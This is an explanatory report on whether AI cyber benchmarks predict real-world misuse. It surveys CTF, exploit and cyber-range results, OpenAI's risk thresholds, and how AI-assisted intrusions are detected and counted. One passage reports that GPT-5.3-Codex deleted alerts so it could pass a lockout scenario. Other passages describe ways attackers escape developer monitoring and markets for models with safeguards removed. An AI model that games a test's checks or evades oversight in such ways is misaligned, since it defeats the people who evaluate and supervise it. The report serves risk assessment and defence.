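# Cyber misuse as a test of whether AI capability benchmarks track real-world harm

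## The question and the terms it needs

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Some benchmarks cover dangerous skills, such as rescuing a failed experiment with a virus or breaking into a computer. AI companies use the scores when deciding how heavily to guard a new model, and forecasters use them when estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Both groups assume that the scores are related to real-world harm. Nobody can check this directly in biology, because biological attacks almost never happen. But criminals and spies attack computers every day, and some of them now use AI, so cybersecurity is a field where people can test whether higher scores go with more real damage.

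### Why forecasters ask about test scores

An obvious question for forecasters is whether a biological attack will happen by a given date. For example, Anthony, in *Pandemic series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about a significant bioterror attack by 2025. The answer is nearly always no, so it provides very little information about whether the danger grew.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam about troubleshooting virology experiments. The chance of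 a decade without such an epidemic is about 97% (0.997¹⁰) if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and about 86% (0.985¹⁰) if it is 1.5%. After such a decade, someone who had initially considered the two figures equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower one.

Question writers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm they care about. This is usually a capability milestone, a stated level of test performance by an AI model, such as solving a given share of a benchmark. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for finding informative proxies, in which experts build a simplified network of smaller questions that bear on a large one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series from the same project, pairs the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to under 5,000 people before 2100 with four nearer-term indicators.

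Some forecasting questions about weapons can be resolved without an attack. The prediction-market question *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) can resolve "yes" if one of several named safety bodies states explicitly that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. *AI and Biological Risk*, from Forecasting AI Futures, first forecasts when capability thresholds will be reached, as groundwork for a later estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

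These questions at least get answers, sometimes sooner than most forecasters expected. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study thought AI would match the top virology team only after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. With that result, the experts' estimate, taken at face value, implied that the risk for 2028 was about five times the baseline.

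A different proxy, a randomised trial of laboratory skills, pointed the other way. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task (here, a safe substitute for one) with a model than without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed forecasters about the trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

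In 2025, AI matched leading virologists on an exam, but a laboratory trial found that it gave beginners no measurable help. Both results can be right, because the exam and the trial tested different things. No series of attacks exists to compare them with, so deciding which is the better guide to epidemic risk is a matter of judgement. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to connect AI capabilities to that risk using a model with six parameters, ranging from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. He estimated that AI able to coach novices through both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals his central estimate without such AI.

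### Why hacking allows a check

Cybersecurity incidents are far more common. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 security incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received over one million complaints in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 38% of businesses had experienced phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data. The attackers range from opportunists with little skill to state intelligence services. If AI doubled the rate of a common type of attack, the change could show up in the data within a year or two, whereas a doubling of a 0.3%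 risk could go unnoticed for a lifetime.

Cyber tests can also come closer to real misuse than biology tests can. A tester can build a practice network, let a model attack it and wipe the machines afterwards. Biologists face laws, treaties and the danger of publishing harmful findings, so they often measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless procedures (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

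Developers also rely on proxies in cybersecurity. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the points at which AI companies say a model would become too dangerous to release without extra protection. They found that many of these thresholds rest solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have only weak links to empirical evidence. Such evidence can at least be gathered in cybersecurity, but Bengio and colleagues point out a serious weakness: when recorded attacks increase, the cause may be AI, better detection, or something unrelated to either.

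### Words for attacks and words for tests

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a real organisation's computer systems.

Getting into a system is usually only one part of an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe a chain of stages that starts with reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about possible targets and look for weak points. They then prepare their tools and get in. Once inside, they maintain their access, often moving from the first machine to more valuable ones, until they can do what they came for, such as copying data, destroying systems, or, in a ransomware attack, locking the victim's files and demanding money. A failure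 at any stage can end the attack, so skill at one stage is not enough to carry out a whole attack.

Cyberattacks that use AI differ in how much of the work the AI does. In an assisted attack, it helps a person, for example by correcting their code. In a semi-autonomous attack, it carries out part of the attack while people set the direction and step in at some points. In an autonomous attack, it carries out the whole attack alone. The same intrusion could happen in any of these ways, and the victim might not be able to tell which.

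Two common kinds of test are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. In a CTF challenge, the player hacks a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text, called the flag. A computer can score the challenge because it has a clear right answer, and it typically tests one skill or a few. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a player attempts a multi-step attack from start to finish.

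In the table of thresholds that Jackson and colleagues compiled, one outcome Meta wants to prevent is the fully automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. Meta lists the ability to reliably complete complex capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at a professional level as enabling that outcome. This assumes that skill at solving CTF puzzles goes along with the ability to break into real networks.

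An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring its use. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can look for misuse and close accounts. Attackers can run an open-weight model entirely offline, so their activity leaves no trace in the developer's records.

### Attempts, intrusions and losses

"Harm" can mean attempts, successful intrusions or losses, and a statistic for one is a poor substitute for another. IC3 (2026) recorded 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2025, more than for any other crime, but phishing was not among the ten costliest crimes it listed for that year. The tenth, credit card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million, so losses per phishing complaint averaged at most about $1,500. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to divert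 a payment, brought 24,768 complaints and $3 billion in losses, or about $121,000 per complaint. An AI model that doubled phishing would therefore add more complaints than one that doubled business email compromise, but less financial loss.

Something similar happens between kinds of security failure. In Verizon's vocabulary, an incident compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and a breach is an incident that ends in confirmed disclosure of data to someone with no right to it. Finance had 3,809 incidents in the latest data and healthcare 1,492. But only 1,300 of the finance cases were breaches, against 1,438 in healthcare, so the answer to which industry fared worse depends on the column. (Neither word means quite the same as intrusion. An employee who sends a file to the wrong address can cause a breach with no intruder anywhere.)

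Losses can also move in a different direction from intrusions. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches that Verizon examined, up from 44% a year earlier, but 69% of its victims did not pay, and the median payment fell slightly, to $139,875. Ransoms are only part of the loss, since victims who refuse to pay still bear the cost of restoring their systems.

### Three meanings of "track"

People who say that benchmarks track harm may mean that the milestone comes before the misuse. The lead time is the time from the milestone to the first confirmed misuse of the matching kind. If in March a model first gets through a practice network built like a bank's, and the following January a gang uses a model to do the same to a real bank, the lead time is ten months. If the gang had struck the December before the milestone, it would be minus three months. This order matters a great deal to a company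 that wants its safeguards ready in time. But order alone is weak evidence that a benchmark tracks harm, because even a test of whether a model can write a grammatical sentence would have been passed before practically every crime committed with a chatbot.

"Track" can also mean proportion, where higher scores go with more or worse misuse. Suppose the best score on some benchmark is 20% one year, 40% the next and 80% the year after, while confirmed AI-assisted intrusions go from 50 to 100 to 200. The two rise in exact proportion, but this is weak evidence of a link, because the number of people using AI would have grown over the same years, and any two things that grow together will look related. In the fourth year, the score might reach its maximum of 100% while intrusions climb to 1,000. The benchmark would still have given early warning, but it would no longer help in judging how bad misuse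 was getting.

The most demanding meaning of "track" is discrimination, which requires few false alarms (milestones with no matching harm after them) and few misses (harms with no matching milestone before them). For example, a test could cover ten kinds of attack, each with its own milestone, and count misuse only if it follows the milestone within two years.

| | Matching misuse | No matching misuse |
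|---|---|---|
| Models reached the milestone | 4 | 2 (false alarms) |
| Models did not reach it | 1 (a miss) | 3 |

Misuse occurred in four of the six cases with a milestone (67%) and in one of the four without (25%), so it was about 2.7 times as likely when the milestone had been reached. This meaning is closest to what the biosecurity experts gave when they raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%. It requires cases with every combination of milestone and misuse, including those with neither.

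A benchmark can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Its scores might correlate with intrusions but always lag them by a year, if testers built the test only after reading about the attacks. Or every case of misuse might come well after its milestone, while a dozen other milestones are followed by no misuse.

The verdict also depends on which harm someone counts and how long they wait. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, language models could already write fluent deceptive emails, and a surge in phishing seemed likely. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no notable rise in the FBI's phishing complaints for 2023, and an industry group's count fell sharply that spring after a provider of free web addresses shut down. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, working from other counts, reported that phishing had increased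 between 2024 and 2025 and judged that AI had probably contributed. Fluent writing was therefore a false alarm for phishing if we allow one year for the harm to appear, but it may have been a correct warning if we allow three. That warning concerns phishing attempts, and an increase in attempts doesn't show how many more people lost money.

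## What cyber benchmarks measure, and when models passed them

Cyber benchmarks range from short puzzles to simulated company networks. They differ in what the model gets at the start, what it has to produce and how testers score it, so the same model can get very different results on two of them. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's own cyber range but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks made by the security company Irregular.

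### Capture-the-flag challenges

Cybench is a CTF benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. The model works without guidance, and its score is the average share of tasks it solves on a single attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the best model of spring 2026 had essentially saturated Cybench. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer show improvement.

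That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested it on a CTF suite with four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

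Testers also differ in how many attempts they allow. For its own set of professional CTF challenges, OpenAI reports whether the model succeeds in at least one of twelve attempts. If a model solves a challenge 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. The twelve-attempt score is the better guide for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, while the single-attempt score is better for an attacker whom one failure would expose.

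OpenAI acknowledges that CTF challenges follow paths their designers planned. The challenges leave out much of what a criminal group does, such as deceiving employees, staying unnoticed and adapting when the victim responds.

### From known flaws to working exploits

Some benchmarks use flaws from real software. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, and a model succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to files. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 and withholds the description of the flaw and the application's source code, so the model has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI's experts still consider these flaws relatively straightforward. The company uses the test mainly to measure how consistently a model succeeds, since an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect.

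CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each one and has to write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version of the program survives the same input. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, but it still suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. Frontier models can crash at least 95% of the programs when crashes from any flaw are counted.

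Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, criticised tests that stop once a model has crashed a program, because turning a crash into control of the program takes different and harder skills. Their benchmark uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one action, to get as far as it can through a ranked list of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running whatever code the attacker likes. Software checks each step, and V8's normal defences stay on.

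The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested nearly always reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the top of the ladder, on one bug and with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview reached it on 18 of the 41 bugs. A test that stopped at the crash would have missed most of that difference.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has two hours to build an exploit that retrieves a secret string no authorised user can access. An AI judge checks whether it used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120 and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February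 2026, in 15. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws permit such an exploit, so no model could succeed in all 898 cases.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 31% to 8% if any route to the secret string counts, not just the intended flaw. On that looser count, Mythos Preview has 226 successes and GPT-5.5 has 210. The stricter rule makes models easier to compare, but an attacker would be satisfied with either route.

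Lee and Brumley object to benchmarks that switch off defences and to the use of AI judges. Results from Wang and colleagues support the first objection. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with standard protections off, then repeated the successful cases with them on. Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 in none of its 15. The second objection seems less serious here, because when Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 cases, one judge agreed with the experts on all of them and the other on 56.

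Anthropic's SCONE-bench comes closest to measuring losses. Its targets are smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the score is the value of the funds a model can steal in a simulation. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 contracts with real exploits that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, stealing a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The total depends on how much money each contract held, so one contract with a large balance can outweigh several small ones.

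### Cyber ranges

All these tests give the model one target and a fairly narrow job. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench* because models did well on single tasks but failed when they had to order the tasks or recover from their own mistakes. By June 2026, Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5, was completing 36.7% of its runs on that benchmark.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Models are scored on the number of steps they complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

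A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves technology that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

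Both networks are easy targets because the attacker starts with access, nobody is defending them, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive research and has a network with separate sections for its offices, its administrators and its research. The model gets a computer connected to the network but no login details for the network. Its only goal is to gain administrative control of the research section, and the score records only whether it succeeds.

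On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Although Constantin's headline says five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

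The result is much stronger evidence about real networks than The Last Ones was, but a few things still made the task easier. Zero Energy had automated protective software, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI had to switch off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The simulation had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so the result is better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of how they would get in. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, as testers usually do to measure raw ability.

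The lack of defenders who respond to attacks may be the most important gap in these benchmarks, because models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at other skills. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges in February 2026. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra scored 100% on both network attacks and vulnerability research. The comparison is rough because Irregular may not have used identical challenges in both months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the think tank RAND recommends tests with active defenders.

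OpenAI's own range has a scenario of this kind, in which too many alerts temporarily lock the model out. GPT-5.3-Codex at first got around this by finding a way to delete the alerts. OpenAI had not intended that to be possible, and once it closed the gap, the model failed the scenario. It is hard to know how to count the first result, because real networks also contain mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones.

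### Token budgets and scaffolds

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Higher limits raised scores on the cyber tests, and newer models generally gained more from them, so a fixed low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

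ExploitGym shows the same pattern with time. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, keep track of its work and try again. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, and that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap. Differences in scaffolding may also explain why an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, beat GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's network attacks (100% against 86%) in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Irregular ran the newer model in OpenAI's coding tool and the older one in its own scaffold.

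Small budgets and simple scaffolds make a benchmark score underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because attackers can choose their own scaffold and spend as much as they like. Leaving out defenders and giving the model a head start make the score an overestimate. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Time horizons and the Cyber-ECI

AISI summarises its results on shorter tasks with an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI assigns each task a human completion time, lets models attempt the tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens each, and estimates the horizon from their success rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This figure applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, since models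 struggle with some things that people do quickly.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The newer estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI derived for software engineering from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

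If Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes is extrapolated with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it reaches about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview, announced that month, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Because the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, AISI can tell that Mythos Preview is well above the earlier trend but not how far above. The suite has only six long tasks and few human timings for them, so a different selection could also have given a noticeably different horizon. For nearly two-thirds of the whole suite, the human times are experts' estimates rather than measured times.

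The 2.5-million-token limit keeps models comparable over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit, so the time horizon does not measure the long efforts at which the newest models excel.

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, including most of those described above, into one score. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months before the line would have (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months before (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is stronger than the evidence for any particular gap between the two models.

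Some people had seen no difference between these models. Epoch AI gives two explanations: some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to distinguish the two.

The Cyber-ECI mostly measures how well models build exploits. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for the other half of the work, finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. They recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so more searching might explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined.

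### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI defines levels of cyber capability that require stronger safeguards. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can create zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

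In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cyber capability but expected models to cross it soon. It said the same of GPT-5.2-Codex in December. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had passed the company's minimum on professional CTF challenges, CVE-Bench and the cyber range. OpenAI described passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" and said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, so the February date marks when it could no longer rule out that level of capability.

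OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. The two models scored 87% and 90% on that test, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (three at each of 34 tasks). If the cut-off lay between those scores, chance could have moved the declaration by a model generation. The change was clearer on the cyber range, from 8 of 15 scenarios passed to 12, although one success in 16 trials counts as a pass there.

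In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the threshold. This time the evidence included expert-led assessments as well as benchmarks. In those assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

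Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict OpenAI, because zero-day exploits alone meet OpenAI's definition, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Anyone writing a forecasting question about when AI could defeat hardened targets would need to specify the kind of target.

### The dates

| Date | Milestone | Reported by |
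|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | The best models barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks | AISI |
| April 2025 | Models begin to complete expert-level CTF tasks | AISI |
| September 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes | AISI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stays below High | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex stays below High | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex scores 90% on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI treats it as High | OpenAI |
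| April 2026 | Mythos Preview scores 73% on expert-level CTF tasks and completes The Last Ones | AISI |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview gains full control in 18 of 41 ExploitBench cases | Lee and Brumley |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview solves 157 of 898 ExploitGym cases | Wang and colleagues |
| By June 2026 | A newer version of Mythos Preview completes Cooling Tower | AISI |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench | OpenAI |
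| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy | AISI |

Models soon pass new tests. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench on 15 May 2026, and OpenAI reported a perfect score 109 days later. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that such tests cover only the fundamentals (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

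A perfect score can also overstate what a model can do, because the model may have seen the test material or its solutions in training. OpenAI worried about this contamination, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may have been harder. The 39.0% score is still more useful than the perfect one for judging the risk of attacks on recently discovered flaws.

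Most of these milestones give the latest date by which a model had the ability, and the true date may be earlier. A report can only come after the capability exists, and sometimes the test comes later too. Opus 4.6 was on sale in February 2026, but ExploitGym, which showed that the model could write 15 of the exploits, appeared in May. A larger budget or a better scaffold might also have let an older model pass a test that it failed. OpenAI's High declaration is an exception, because the company made it as a precaution and the model may not have had the ability at all.

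## How AI use in real intrusions comes to be known and counted

Benchmark testers have a record of everything the model did, but the victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell whether AI was involved. Most of what outsiders know about attackers' use of AI therefore comes from AI developers' logs, investigations after an attack, criminal forums and government notices.

### Developers' usage logs

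When people use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can see in its logs what they ask for and what the model does. Anthropic uses automated safeguards and its own investigators to find accounts that misuse its models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on where defenders get their information, rates such logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence available. Anthropic used its logs to uncover the first large state-backed attack campaign involving AI.

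Logs are weaker evidence of what attackers achieved, because a developer can read a request for help breaking into a company and never learn whether the attacker got in. Google fills part of this gap by comparing the logs of its Gemini models with evidence from real incidents, such as malware (malicious software) that attackers left behind.

The logs don't record attackers who run open-weight models offline. Attackers can also split the work between several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. The essay predicts that attackers will leave developers' services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, or if safeguards become too strict for them to run attacks there. Better safeguards could therefore make misuse harder to count. If developers reported less misuse in 2027 than in 2026, the reason might be that attackers had lost interest in AI or had switched models.

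Developers also choose what to publish, and a company has more reason to announce that it caught a spy than to describe one it noticed six months late.

### Evidence from the attack itself

Investigators sometimes find malware that contacts a language model while it runs, which proves that the attackers used AI but not that AI made the attack worse. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, describes one such program, LameHug, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. The security company CrowdStrike found that LameHug was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

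Investigators often have to infer AI use from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. Ordinary scripts are fast too, so speed alone is weak evidence. Attackers can also fake or hide these signs.

The best evidence of this kind comes from the attackers' own computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' machines running AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and recovered the instructions the attacker had given Claude Code. Investigators can get such records without the AI developer's cooperation, but they probably get them mostly from careless attackers.

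The victim of an intrusion controls most of the evidence, sometimes together with a company it hires to investigate. Most victims never make the attack public. Many don't investigate deeply enough to find out whether the attacker used AI, since they mainly need to remove the intruder and restore their systems.

### Criminal forums

Researchers read the online forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Google's threat analysts found people selling models with the safeguards removed, as well as a marketplace for AI hacking tools. Dupont and colleagues collected criminals' conversations from January to July 2025 and found that they were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for attacks. Those conversations are more than a year old, and the models have changed a lot since.

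Cybercrime forums are a good place to learn what ordinary criminals want and what they will pay. But much of the talk is uninformed, and some sellers offer poor tools for a quick profit, so a busy market in AI hacking tools doesn't show that the tools work. Skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods on forums. Forum users seldom say which attack they used AI in, so monitoring forums adds little to a count of intrusions. No single company controls this source, but criminals can close it by moving to private channels.

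### Government notices

Governments can combine victims' reports with their own investigations. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses a language model to automate several stages of an intrusion. According to the alert, reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and took the personal information of about 67,000 people in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

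Greig (2026) notes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the alert also draws on private research. Anyone who treats an FBI alert and a company's blog post as two independent sources should therefore check whether the FBI got its information from the post.

Official notices rarely include incidents or victims that can be counted. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, extends the warning from ARTEX to similar tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents. The FBI notice also uses the term "Super Intelligence" for tools like ARTEX, which the November alert had described as driven by a large language model, so someone searching official notices for one term could miss those that use the other.

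The closest available figure to a count of attacks is the number of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. The November alert counted over 1,600 early that month and said the true total was probably much higher. ThreatRoundup later reported 8,427 panels seen at any time between 1 June and 24 November. Neither figure shows how many attacks took place, because security researchers also run the tool and a single panel could be used for many attacks or none.

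Some official warnings are forecasts. Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, reports that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is useful to planners, but it can't be counted as an incident.

### The AI Hacking Incidents ledger

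Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, has compiled a public ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, from reports published by AI developers, security companies, governments and the press. Each entry is one operation whose attackers are said or credibly suspected to have used AI. The ledger had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Entries | AI reportedly did attack work | Share |
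|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" here covers semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks. Over the whole period, the ledger lists 197 assisted, 67 semi-autonomous and 25 autonomous attacks. If entries kept arriving at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, 2.5 times as many as 2025. The final number could be higher, because reports often appear months after an attack.

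Each entry has one of three evidence grades. For the 146 "confirmed" entries, the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as logs, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a model. For the 110 "strong" entries, a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The 33 "suspected" entries are plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

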